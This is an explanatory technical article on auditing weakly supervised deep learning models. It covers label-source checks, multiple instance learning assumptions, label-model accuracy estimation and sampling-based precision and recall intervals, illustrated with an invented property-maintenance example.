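# Interpreting and verifying the outputs of weakly supervised deep learning models

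## What weak supervision is and why its outputs are hard to check

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model with labels that are few, coarse or unreliable, or with no labels for the task at all. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "cancer" for a scanned microscope slide or "complaint" for a customer's email. Good labels come from people who know the subject, and their time is expensive, so hospitals, companies and laboratories often train on cheaper substitutes. The resulting models can be very good, but they are hard to audit because checking whether they work requires the same labels that were missing from training.

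### Training with and without expert labels

Ordinary supervised training starts from $n$ examples, each a pair of an input $x_i$ and its correct answer $y_i$. A neural network is a function $f$ with a very large number of adjustable weights, which turns an input into a predicted label. A loss function $L$ gives a small number when the prediction matches the answer and a large one when it does not, and training adjusts the weights to bring down the average loss:

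$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

*Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) takes this recipe as the baseline from which weak supervision departs. Users care about a different quantity, the probability $P(f(x) \neq y)$ that the network is wrong on a new example. Engineers estimate it by holding back some examples with expert labels and counting the network's mistakes on them. An expert label is one made by a competent person or a reliable procedure and treated as correct until someone shows otherwise. Expert labels are therefore used for both training and checking, and a project that cannot afford them for training can rarely afford many for checking.

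Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides weak supervision into three types: incomplete, where labels are few; inexact, where they are coarse; and inaccurate, where they are unreliable.

Sometimes experts have labelled only a small part of the data. Active learning uses the labelling budget on the examples that look most informative. Semi-supervised learning uses no further human help and assumes that similar inputs should get similar outputs. Zhou warns that unlabelled data can also make a model worse, because more than one model can fit the data and training may settle on a poor one.

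Pathology supplies the standard case of coarse labels. A digital slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, too large for a network to take in whole, so software cuts it into patches; at 512 by 512 pixels, a slide of that size gives roughly 38,000 of them. The pathologist's diagnosis covers the whole slide. Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, describe the usual way round this. Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains on groups of items when only the group has a label. A network turns each patch into a list of numbers, a pooling step combines the lists into one summary of the slide (often an average in which each patch has its own "attention weight"), and a last step turns the summary into a diagnosis. If $y_k$ is 1 for a diseased patch and 0 for a healthy one, the standard assumption about the slide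 label $Y$ is:

$$Y = 0 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_k y_k = 0, \qquad Y = 1 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A negative label thus determines the label of every patch, but a positive label on a slide of $K$ patches is compatible with $2^K - 1$ different patterns of disease.

The method nonetheless works well at the slide level. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* cites work by Campanella and colleagues, who used more than 30,000 slides of prostate, breast and skin tissue and reached an AUC of 0.986 at detecting cancer. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Sometimes only a slide-level label exists. In *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models*, Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen (2025) mention patient outcome and response to treatment, which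 no pathologist could mark on a patch.

Unreliable labels come from sources that are sometimes wrong, such as a program that extracts labels from medical reports. *CheXpert* (2019) is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program produced its training labels by searching radiologists' written reports for 14 kinds of observation. It marks most conditions positive, negative, uncertain or blank. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) explains that a blank means the report did not mention the condition, so treating a blank as "absent" adds a negative label that the report did not give. Radiologists who read the report also do not always arrive at the same labels as radiologists who look at the image. Even a program that read every report perfectly would carry that discrepancy into the training data.

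*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists other sources of this kind: keyword rules written by specialists, database lookups, off-the-shelf text tools, crowd workers, and models built for a related task. Researchers have since also used language models to answer a prompt about each example (*Language Models in the Loop*, 2022) or to write the labelling code (*ScriptoriumWS*, 2025). Some weak labels are correct but indirect. Wang and colleagues cover labels that name a class the example does *not* belong to, labels that give several candidate classes with only one correct, and comparisons in which a doctor estimates how much more likely one patient is than another to have a disease, without giving a probability for either.

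A model may be used for a task without having been trained on any labels for it. For example, a language model learns largely by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, but a user may then ask it whether a contract clause is unfair. The supervisor may also know less than the model, a situation studied in research on "weak-to-strong generalization".

In practice, the kinds of weak supervision mix. For one task, Afonso and colleagues trained networks to detect mutations in the gene TP53, but they knew the mutation status only of each patient, not of each slide. They assumed that every diagnostic slide from a positive patient contained the mutation, and that the mutated tissue was extensive enough to appear in the patches they sampled. The labels were coarse, and they were also wrong wherever either assumption failed.

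### One pipeline, from raw reports to flags

In this invented example, a company that manages blocks of flats has 100,000 maintenance reports, each with a few sentences from a technician and a priority code from the dispatcher. The company wants to find the reports that describe a safety fault, meaning a defect that could injure someone. Nobody has read through the reports to look for these faults.

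The company follows the three stages that *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical: write labelling rules, merge their votes, and train a network on the result. The company writes three rules. A labelling rule (called a "labelling function" in papers) is a small program, keyword list or model prompt that gives an example a weak label or abstains.

- The keyword rule votes "safety fault" if the report contains a word such as "smoke", "gas" or "sparks", and otherwise abstains.
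- The priority rule votes "safety fault" for urgent jobs and "no fault" for routine ones, and abstains when the dispatcher left the code empty.
- The prompt rule asks a language model whether the report describes a defect that could injure someone. It abstains when the reply is neither yes nor no.

One report reads: "Painted over smoke stain on kitchen ceiling before new tenant moves in." The dispatcher marked it urgent because of the moving date. The keyword rule votes for a fault because the report contains "smoke", the priority rule votes for a fault because of the urgent code, and the prompt rule votes against. The majority vote therefore labels the report a safety fault in the training set, which is plainly wrong. A label model, which estimates each rule's accuracy and weights its votes accordingly, might have chosen a different label, but it would also have had to do so without the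 true answers.

The company repeats this for the whole archive, leaves out any report on which all three rules abstain, and trains a neural network to predict the merged label from the technician's text alone. It then runs the network on all 100,000 reports. The network flags 12,000 as safety faults and leaves the other 88,000 unflagged. None of these steps has required anyone to know the correct answer for any report. The company's safety officer can recognise a fault from a written report, but she has time to read only 400 of them, or 0.4% of the archive.

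### What an auditor can ask

An audit of such a model has to establish three things: how often the model is right, whether a particular output is right, and what that output depends on. Evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

A model's accuracy is measured over a whole collection of outputs, and a single percentage can hide most of what matters. The company needs to know what share of its 12,000 flags are real faults and what share of all real faults the network caught. If the safety officer reads only flagged reports, she will learn about false alarms but not about faults among the 88,000 unflagged reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) describes a check with this limit, in which a radiologist reviewed the text-mined labels of a public chest X-ray collection. He looked only at whether the findings named in the labels were present,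 so the check could show how often a positive label was right but not how often a negative one was. Overall accuracy also misleads when one class dominates. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark includes a dataset of contract terms in which more than 90% of the examples belong to one class, so a program that always names that class would be over 90% accurate and useless. They scored that dataset with an average that gives every class equal weight.

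A model that is right 95% of the time makes 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 reports, and its accuracy rate doesn't show which reports it got wrong. A resident who wants to know whether her boiler is dangerous needs to know whether the model is right about her report.

A flag can be correct for a bad reason, so checking that an output is correct doesn't show what it depends on. If the dispatcher marks most jobs urgent when someone is about to move in, the network can learn that the words "new tenant" predict a safety fault. It will then use those two words to flag both a gas leak found before a move, correctly, and the smoke stain, wrongly. Measured performance may not reveal such differences. In a tumour-detection task, Afonso and colleagues found that two network architectures with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.96 were sensitive to different features of the tissue. For models trained on rules, explaining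 an output also requires examining how the training labels were made. As *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) points out, the merged labels directly determine how the final model behaves, and those labels depend on the rules and the method that combined them.

### Why agreement with weak labels is not accuracy

The company has 400 expert readings and nearly 100,000 weak labels. Scoring the network against the weak labels measures its agreement with them, which can rise as its accuracy falls, and vice versa.

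In a two-class task, a labelling rule might label every example and be right 90% of the time. A network that copies the rule exactly scores 100% against the rule's labels, but it is right only 90% of the time because it also copies the rule's mistakes.

Now take a better network, right 95% of the time. On 100,000 reports the rule is wrong about 10,000 and the network about 5,000. Let $c$ be the number of reports on which both are wrong. With only two classes, two wrong answers must match, so the network and the rule disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The rule alone is wrong on $10{,}000 - c$ reports and the network alone on $5{,}000 - c$, for a total of $15{,}000 - 2c$ disagreements. Since $c$ can be anything from 0 to 5,000, the network's score against the rule ranges from 85% (at $c = 0$) to 95% (at $c = 5{,}000$). The better network therefore always scores lower than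 the copy, and an engineer who keeps whichever version agrees best with the rule will discard the more accurate one.

An auditor also can't work out the network's exact accuracy from its agreement with the rule, even if the rule's accuracy is known. Suppose the two agree on 86% of cases and the rule is right on 90%. By the same arithmetic, the network's accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how many mistakes they share, which can't be determined from agreement alone.

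Agreement with the rule's labels can still rank networks correctly if the rule's mistakes are sufficiently random. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) analyses class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class. If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped at random, a network of accuracy $p$ has an expected agreement of $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The 95% network scores 86%, and more accurate networks score higher. But the formula does not hold for the copying network, which would need an accuracy of 112.5% to score 100%. Keyword rules fail on every smoke stain, which is a pattern a network can learn, rather than at random. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) recalls experiments in which deep networks fitted even random labels in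 their training data.

The terminology is also inconsistent. That same work defines test accuracy as the share of predictions that match the *observed* label, whereas *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives accuracy on clean examples as the typical measure. Anyone who reads "95% test accuracy" in the documentation of a weakly supervised model therefore needs to find out which measure was used.

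Experiments support this arithmetic. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested five training methods on eight English text datasets and compared ways of choosing the training settings. When they chose settings by accuracy on expert-labelled examples, all five methods beat the weak labels they had learned from. When they chose by agreement with weak labels, the methods barely beat those labels, and the chosen settings performed no better than random ones in the three methods that can run without validation data. These results are averages over one family of text tasks, and other data may behave differently.

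The same group also argued that ten or twenty expert labels per class are often worth more as training data than all the weak labels. In their 2025 reply, Zhang and colleagues attributed that result to easy datasets. On banking queries with 77 possible intents, a network trained only on expert labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one that started from weak labels. This seems a fair correction about training, but it does not help the auditor much. The weakly supervised networks in the reply also used expert labels to decide when to stop training, and the people who wrote the rules worked from labelled examples, 250 for the largest datasets. Neither group measured a model without expert labels.

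### What it means that an output "cannot be predicted in advance"

People often say that the outputs of these models cannot be predicted. They mean at least three things by this, and the consequences for an auditor differ greatly among them.

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, as when a model predicts on the day of a biopsy whether the patient will respond to treatment. The auditor can still measure the model on earlier patients whose outcomes are known, look for outputs that contradict each other or known facts, and wait for this patient's outcome. For some tasks, a verifier, meaning a program, model or person that judges whether an output is correct, can also check the output itself. For example, a mathematician can check the steps of a proof without having known beforehand that the theorem was true.

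More often the answer can be found, but finding it takes time. A pathologist usually needs several minutes for one sample, according to *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, and marking every patch takes far longer. If each report took six minutes, an invented figure, the safety officer's 400 readings would fill a 40-hour week, and the full archive would take her 10,000 hours. Here the auditor can settle any single case and estimate the overall rate from a sample, but she cannot settle every case.

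Or the output may be impossible to predict without running the model, because there is no quicker way to compute the result from the input and millions of weights. This doesn't affect how hard the output is to check. Few people can predict the product of two twenty-digit numbers, but anyone with a calculator can verify it. The company can run its network on the smoke-stain report, delete the words "new tenant", and run it again to see whether the flag depends on those words. Someone who knows what counts as a safety fault still has to judge whether the stain is one.

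## Checking the label sources before trusting the model

A weakly supervised network learns its label sources' mistakes along with their correct labels, so an audit begins with the sources. Most of this step needs no expert labels. The auditor lists the sources, compares their votes, and judges whether the assumptions used to merge those votes are plausible.

### Listing the sources and comparing their votes

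The list should include every rule, database, prompt, report-reading program and annotator that supplied a label, with a note of who wrote it and which part of the input it reads. One resource may need several entries. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for merging labelling rules and uses it to find sentences that report a chemical causing a disease. Some of the rules label sentences using a toxicology database, with separate rules for its "Causes" and "Treats" lists because parts of a database can differ in accuracy and in how many examples they cover.

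Three counts then describe each rule. Coverage is the share of examples on which the rule votes. Overlap is the share on which it votes and at least one other rule votes too, and conflict is the share on which it votes and at least one other rule votes differently. For the property company's 100,000 maintenance reports, the counts might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Rule | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict |
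|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 9.0% | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| Priority code | 80.0% | 79.5% | 15.5% |
| Language-model prompt | 98.3% | 80.8% | 16.2% |

The prompt rule votes alone on 17,500 reports, the difference between its coverage and its overlap. On these reports, the training label is the language model's answer, with no other source to compare it with. On the 16,200 reports where the prompt rule conflicts with another, at least one rule must be wrong. The keyword rule conflicts with another rule on more than half of the reports it votes on, so the auditor should probably read that rule first. A low conflict rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two rules that search for the same word make the same mistakes and never conflict.

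When two rules both label every example, their error rates can't differ by more than the share of examples on which they disagree, as Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*. If two rules disagree on 10% of reports and an expert finds the first wrong on 15%, the second is wrong on 5% to 25%.

An auditor should also check that nobody has turned abstentions into votes. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) mention a rule that searches television captions for "Bernie Sanders" to find interviews with him. The name is good evidence of an interview, but its absence is weak evidence against one, since people rarely repeat it once the interview has started. When the researchers replaced abstentions with random votes, performance fell by 25.6 points.

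The average number of votes per example gives a rough idea of how much a label model can add to a majority vote, because few votes leave few conflicts to settle. Across five applications that averaged between 1.2 and 2.3 votes per example, Ratner and colleagues found that their label model improved label accuracy by 0.1 to 7.0 points. Two of the five had the same average, 1.2, but one gained 0.1 points and the other 2.8.

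Even when coverage is low, the final network can correctly classify examples that no rule votes on. In the chemical-disease task, none of the 33 rules voted on a sentence about muscle weakness after a patient received magnesium, but the trained network still classified it correctly. On such examples, however, the network is generalizing beyond its rules, so the rules provide no direct evidence about whether it is right.

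### When a group's label does not fit its items

Coarse labels need a different check because a slide usually has one diagnosis, which leaves no votes to compare. The auditor instead has to examine the standard MIL assumption that a group is positive exactly when it contains at least one positive item.

The data may not satisfy the assumption that every positive group contains at least one positive item. In the TP53 mutation task, Afonso and colleagues kept only 60% of the lowest-magnification patches on slides that had many of them. If only one patch on such a slide showed the mutation, the sample would miss it 40% of the time. The chance of missing every such patch falls to about 6% with three and about 1% with five. Each complete miss gives the network a positive group with no positive item, which can only teach it something false. The breast-cancer slides in this task were at least 90%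 tumour, so complete misses were probably rare, provided that most of the tumour carried the mutation.

Negative labels can also be misleading. If a pathologist overlooks a small tumour, the slide's negative label implies that every patch is healthy, including those that show the tumour. In a variant known as threshold MIL, a group's label depends on how many positive items it contains, so a single positive item isn't enough to determine the label.

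A model may violate the assumption even when the data satisfy it. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested five of the most prominent neural networks for MIL, including the widely used attention version, and found that all five violated it. Each could learn to label a group positive unless it contained evidence against that label. A cancer detector of this kind might diagnose cancer because some harmless feature was missing. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding harmless content to a malicious file.

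The cause is how these networks combine items. An older and less popular design, mi-Net, scores each item separately and takes the highest score, so an extra healthy item cannot lower the result. In the five popular designs, the last part of the network can use information from all the items without this constraint. The additive model that Afonso and colleagues tested adds up patch scores that can be negative, so enough healthy-looking patches can outweigh a diseased one, which the standard assumption doesn't allow.

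To expose the problem, Raff and Holt built artificial datasets with an easy signal that violates the assumption and a slightly harder one that follows it. In the test data, they changed the easy signal in a way that should not affect a valid model. A model failed if its AUC was above 0.5 on the training data and below 0.5 on the test data. A model that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so a lower test score meant the model had learned the wrong signal. mi-Net and a newer method called CausalMIL passed the test of the standard assumption. Passing doesn't prove that a method follows the assumption, since one method known to violate it also passed. Failing shows that a design can learn the wrong signal when one is available, but it doesn't show that a particular hospital's model has done so.

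An auditor can look for the same fault in a trained model with healthy slides. Any selection of patches from a healthy slide is also healthy. The auditor can remove some patches, such as all those showing fat, and run the model again. If the output turns positive, the model was treating something in the removed patches as evidence of health.

### How a label model rates rules without expert labels

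When several rules vote on the same examples, a label model can estimate each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. The method Fu and colleagues use is short enough to work through by hand.

Write the true label as $Y = +1$ for a safety fault and $Y = -1$ for no fault, and write the vote of rule $i$ as $\lambda_i$ in the same way. Suppose for now that every rule votes on every report. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is $+1$ when the rule is right and $-1$ when it is wrong. Its average is the rule's score, a measure of how strongly its votes correlate with the truth:

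$$a_i = E[\lambda_i Y] = 2p_i - 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the rule's accuracy. A rule that is always right scores 1, a coin toss scores 0, and a rule that is always wrong scores $-1$.

Nobody can compute $a_i$ directly without knowing $Y$. But anyone with the votes can compute the average product of two rules' votes, $E[\lambda_i \lambda_j]$, which is the share of reports on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The method then makes two assumptions. The rules' errors are independent given the true label, so that among real faults, for example, a mistake by one rule makes a mistake by another no more likely. The errors are also symmetric, meaning that each rule is equally accurate on faults and non-faults. Since $Y^2$ is always 1,

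$$E[\lambda_i \lambda_j] = E[(\lambda_i Y)(\lambda_j Y)] = E[\lambda_i Y]\,E[\lambda_j Y] = a_i a_j$$

The second equality depends on both assumptions. If two rules were both good at recognising faults and poor at recognising harmless jobs, they would tend to be right or wrong together as the true label changed, even if their errors were independent within each class. The company's keyword rule breaks the symmetry completely because it only votes "fault", so its votes are all correct on real faults and all wrong on everything else. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) gives a version that estimates a rule's accuracy separately for each class. This version requires the true class proportions and still assumes that the rules are independent given the true label.

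Three rules give three products and three unknown scores. Dividing out two of the scores leaves the third:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}$$

Suppose the pairwise values are 0.48 for rules 1 and 2, 0.40 for rules 1 and 3, and 0.30 for rules 2 and 3, which correspond to agreement on 74%, 70% and 65% of reports. Then $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64$, so $a_1 = 0.8$. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = 0.5$. Since $p_i = (1 + a_i)/2$, we can calculate, without an expert reading any reports, that the rules are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time.

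The scores $-0.8$, $-0.6$ and $-0.5$, which would mean accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%, fit the same three values equally well, because two negative numbers have the same product as their positive counterparts. The method must therefore also assume that most rules beat chance, or at least, as Fu and colleagues put it, that they do so on average. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it cannot be confirmed from unlabelled reports. If experts can establish that just one rule beats chance, its positive score determines the signs of the others.

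Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but contains the factor $1/a_{\min}^5$, where $a_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the size of the rules' scores. This factor is 32 if the weakest rule is 75% accurate and 100,000 if it is 55% accurate. The actual error may be far below the bound, but ratings that depend on nearly random rules deserve little trust. With more than three rules, each rule belongs to several groups of three, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the resulting estimates. Using one randomly chosen group for each rule instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

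### When rules share their mistakes

Now suppose rules 2 and 3 use the same keyword list and therefore make many of the same mistakes. Their true accuracies are still 80% and 75%, and each agrees with rule 1 as often as before. But they agree with each other on 80% of reports instead of 65%, which raises their pairwise value from 0.30 to 0.60. The formula now gives $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.32$, so rule 1's estimated accuracy is 78%. The same calculation gives 92% for rule 2 and 85% for rule 3, so the most accurate rule gets the lowest estimate.

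This changes the training labels a great deal. This example assumes that faults and non-faults are equally common and that the rules' mistakes follow the same pattern in both. On 18% of reports, rules 2 and 3 both vote against rule 1. Rule 1 is right on 62.5% of these, but a label model that treats the rules as independent and uses the mistaken ratings gives rule 1's answer a probability of only 4.8%.

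Ratner and colleagues describe an even worse case with ten rules. Five are copies of one another and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the good rules' accuracy at 50%. Few real projects will be this extreme, but Ratner and colleagues often saw users write dependent rules. Some of these rules searched for slightly different versions of one pattern, some used the same text in two forms, and some drew on overlapping databases.

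With only three rules, the equations usually have a solution whether or not the rules are independent, so nothing in the votes reveals the problem. A fourth rule makes a check possible. If all four are independent, then

$$E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]E[\lambda_3\lambda_4] = E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]E[\lambda_2\lambda_4] = E[\lambda_1\lambda_4]E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]$$

because each side equals $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. Add an independent rule with 70% accuracy to the example. The first two products are 0.096, but the shared keyword list doubles the third to 0.192. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, though it could equally mean that rules 1 and 4 share mistakes. The auditor has to read the rules to find out which pair it is.

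A mistake shared by all the rules can pass even this check. The label model infers a hidden label that would explain the agreements, but that label need not be the true one. If every rule responds to alarming language, the model may be estimating how well they detect alarming language rather than safety faults.

A label model can also include the dependencies between rules. *Data Programming* (2016) lets users specify which rules depend on one another, while Snorkel can infer this from the votes. In one test, Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 rules that different people had written to find mentions of married couples. Their label model with inferred dependencies reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual participant's rules. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Some of the gain may come from having more rules.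 On the chemical-disease task, performance fell again once the model included too many dependencies. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, show that adding unnecessary dependencies can cause substantial error, even when they look sensible. Asking for the label model's results with and without the suspected dependencies seems safer than trusting either version.

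Label sources are obviously suspect when they are several prompts to one language model. A company might ask the same model whether a report describes a danger, whether an engineer should visit today, and whether someone could get hurt. Although these look like three sources, all the answers come from one network with one set of training data. An error in how the network interprets a technician's abbreviation may therefore affect its answers to all three prompts. Suppose each prompt is right 80% of the time and each pair agrees on 96% of reports. Every pairwise value is then 0.92, and the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 98% for each prompt.

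High agreement between prompts shows that the answers are stable under rewording, but the model can give the same wrong answer to every prompt. A cautious auditor would therefore combine the three prompts' votes and count them as one source. The agreement still helps in estimating accuracy. Because each pair of the three prompts disagrees on only 4% of reports, an expert check that finds one prompt 80% accurate also shows that each of the others is between 76% and 84% accurate. Prompts to a different company's model may add more information, but the two models could have learned from much of the same text, so their independence also needs checking.

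### Rules that work better on some inputs than on others

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when a rule's accuracy varies across reports. Suppose half of the company's reports come from old buildings and half from new ones. Three rules are each 90% accurate on the old buildings and 60% accurate on the new ones, with independent and symmetric errors within each half. Each rule is 75% accurate overall. But all three fail more often on reports from new buildings, so their errors are not independent across the whole archive. The pairwise values are therefore 0.34 instead of 0.25, and the formula gives an accuracy of 79% for each rule.

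The overall error is only four points, but the error for new buildings is larger. If faults and non-faults are equally common and all three rules vote "fault", the label model gives the report a 98% probability of being a fault. For a new building, the correct figure is 77%. An auditor can find this error by calculating coverage, conflict and estimated accuracy separately for each building type, hospital, scanner or year. In this example, separate calculations recover the correct accuracies of 90% and 60%. The method only works for groups that someone thinks to separate, and its accuracy estimates will be unstable for small groups with weak rules.

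A source's accuracy may also change over time, for example when a new dispatcher uses the urgent code differently. In simulated data, Fu and colleagues compared estimating ratings once from all the data with updating them over a moving window of recent examples. Using all the data worked better when accuracy changed little, because it provided more examples, but the moving window worked better when there were large periodic changes. A label model fitted two years ago therefore needs checking against recent votes before it labels new reports.

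### Confidence intervals without assuming independent rules

Álvarez and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by giving a range instead of a single estimate. They consider every set of label probabilities consistent with what the auditor knows about the rules, then find the highest and lowest share of a label that those sets allow.

For two classes and rules that always vote, let $q_i$ be the probability that report $i$ is a fault. If rule $j$ votes "fault" on report $i$, its chance of being wrong is $w_{ij} = 1 - q_i$, and if it votes "no fault", $w_{ij} = q_i$. Suppose an expert check estimates the rule's error rate as $\hat e_j$, with a margin of error $m_j$. For a chosen group $G$ of reports, the method solves

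$$\max \text{ and } \min \ \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ij} - \hat e_j\right| \le m_j \ \text{ for every rule } j$$

The full method also handles more classes, abstentions, and rules that give probabilities. It can add constraints that need no expert, such as how often each rule disagrees with the majority vote. None of these constraints requires the rules' errors to be independent.

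An example with one rule shows how the range arises. Suppose the rule flags 20% of the reports, and the safety officer finds it wrong on 10 of 100 randomly chosen ones. The standard error is 3 points, so we assume an error rate between 7% and 13%, one standard error either side of the estimate. If all the mistakes are false alarms, up to 13 of every 20 flags are wrong. If they are all missed faults, every flag is correct. The share of real faults is therefore between 35% and 100% among the flagged reports, and between 0% and about 16% among the unflagged ones. More rules add more constraints, which can narrow both ranges.

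If the margins cover all the rules' true error rates with 95% probability, the ranges for every possible group are all correct at once with at least 95% probability. The auditor can therefore look at the results for one group, choose a smaller group inside it and calculate again without losing the guarantee. A useful first group is all the reports that the label model rates as at least 90% likely to be faults. If the range for their true share of faults were 50% to 70%, the label model would be badly overconfident.

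Álvarez and colleagues tested the method with error rates estimated from 100 randomly chosen expert-labelled examples. They showed ranges for one dataset of animal images and one of film reviews. With a margin of one standard error, the ranges contained the true share in all of their experiments, and adding rules narrowed the ranges. This is encouraging, but a 95% guarantee would need a larger margin. They also calculated wider ranges using 95% intervals for each rule's error rate.

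The method can also produce a single probability for each example by minimising the worst-case loss over all the allowed sets. On seven of eight datasets, this had the lowest error rate or tied for it. Some of the advantage probably comes from the 100 expert labels, since most of the competing methods used none. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, the new method was wrong on 3% of examples, against 40% for both Snorkel and the method of Fu and colleagues, but an earlier method that used the same number of expert labels was also wrong on 3%.

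Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges are wide for small groups and when there are few rules. The range for a single report will often be too wide to be useful. The ranges also describe the true labels in a group, so bounding the trained network's accuracy requires a further calculation. The property company would need to use 100 of the safety officer's 400 readings for this method, and with only three rules, the ranges might still be wide for the groups that matter most.

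## Measuring accuracy with a small expert-labelled sample

Checking the label sources can reveal bad training labels, but it can't show how often the finished network is right. To measure that, the property company has to compare some of the network's outputs with expert labels. How much the company learns from the safety officer's 400 readings depends on how it picks the reports and what else it uses the readings for.

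### Drawing the sample and keeping it apart

An audit sample is a set of outputs that an auditor draws by a known random procedure and gives to experts to check. The company lists every output that the accuracy estimate should cover, picks 400 with a random-number generator, and records which ones were picked before anyone reads a report. The officer has to read all 400 reports. If she skips the confusing ones, the estimate will probably be too high, because the network is likely to struggle with those too. She should read each report without seeing the network's flag, which could sway her in doubtful cases.

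Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that shows how much an accuracy estimate depends on drawing the sample at random. Suppose the network is right on 381 of the 400 reports. If nobody knows how the company chose them, the network could be wrong on all of the other 99,600 or right on all of them, which puts its accuracy anywhere from 0.4% to 99.98%. A random draw makes both extremes very improbable. The size of the archive hardly matters, because 400 randomly drawn reports give almost as precise an estimate for a million reports as for 100,000.

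Sampling needs more care when items come in groups. Patches from one microscope slide resemble each other, so 400 patches from four slides may give an auditor little more information than one patch from each slide. A hospital should first draw patients at random, then draw slides or patches from each of those patients.

The company must also keep the audit sample separate from any data it uses to build or choose the network. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and keeps the one that scores best on the 400 reports. Chance moves each score by about one point. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will average about 97%, and the company will overstate the network's accuracy by about two points. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. The same problem arises when engineers use the sample to decide when to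 stop training, where to set the threshold for a flag, or how to word a labelling rule. The company can use an audit reading for a second purpose only if nothing about the network depends on that reading.

### Precision and recall from 400 readings

Precision is the share of flagged reports that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the network flags. The company could draw its 400 reports from the whole archive (the random design) or draw 200 from the 12,000 flagged reports and 200 from the 88,000 unflagged ones (the split design). The results below are invented.

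Under the random design, 48 of the 400 reports are flagged, and 34 of those are real faults. Of the 352 unflagged reports, 5 are faults. Precision is therefore 34/48, or 71%, and recall is 34/39, or 87%.

Each figure needs an interval. For a proportion $\hat p$ out of $n$ readings, the Wilson interval is a standard choice that holds up fairly well when $n$ is small:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

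With $z = 1.96$, intervals computed this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The formula gives 57% to 82% for precision and 73% to 94% for recall.

Under the split design, the officer finds 140 faults among the 200 flagged reports and 3 among the 200 unflagged ones, so precision is 70%. To estimate recall, each count has to be scaled up to the archive, because the officer read one flagged report in 60 but only one unflagged report in 440. The flagged reports contain about $12{,}000 \times 0.70 = 8{,}400$ faults and the unflagged ones about $88{,}000 \times 0.015 = 1{,}320$, so recall is $8{,}400/9{,}720$, or 86%. Dividing 140 by 143 without scaling would give 98%, which is badly wrong.

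The Wilson formula doesn't apply to this ratio. One workable method puts the interval on the logarithm of the odds that the network catches a fault. Write $N_1$ and $N_0$ for the numbers of flagged and unflagged reports, $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the numbers read, and $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ for the shares that were faults:

$$\ln\frac{N_1\hat p_1}{N_0\hat p_0} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p_1}{n_1\hat p_1}+\frac{1-\hat p_0}{n_0\hat p_0}}$$

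This gives $1.85 \pm 1.13$. Turning each end $x$ back into a share with $e^x/(1+e^x)$ gives a recall between 67% and 95%.

| | Random design | Split design |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 71% (57% to 82%) | 70% (63% to 76%) |
| Recall | 87% (73% to 94%) | 86% (67% to 95%) |

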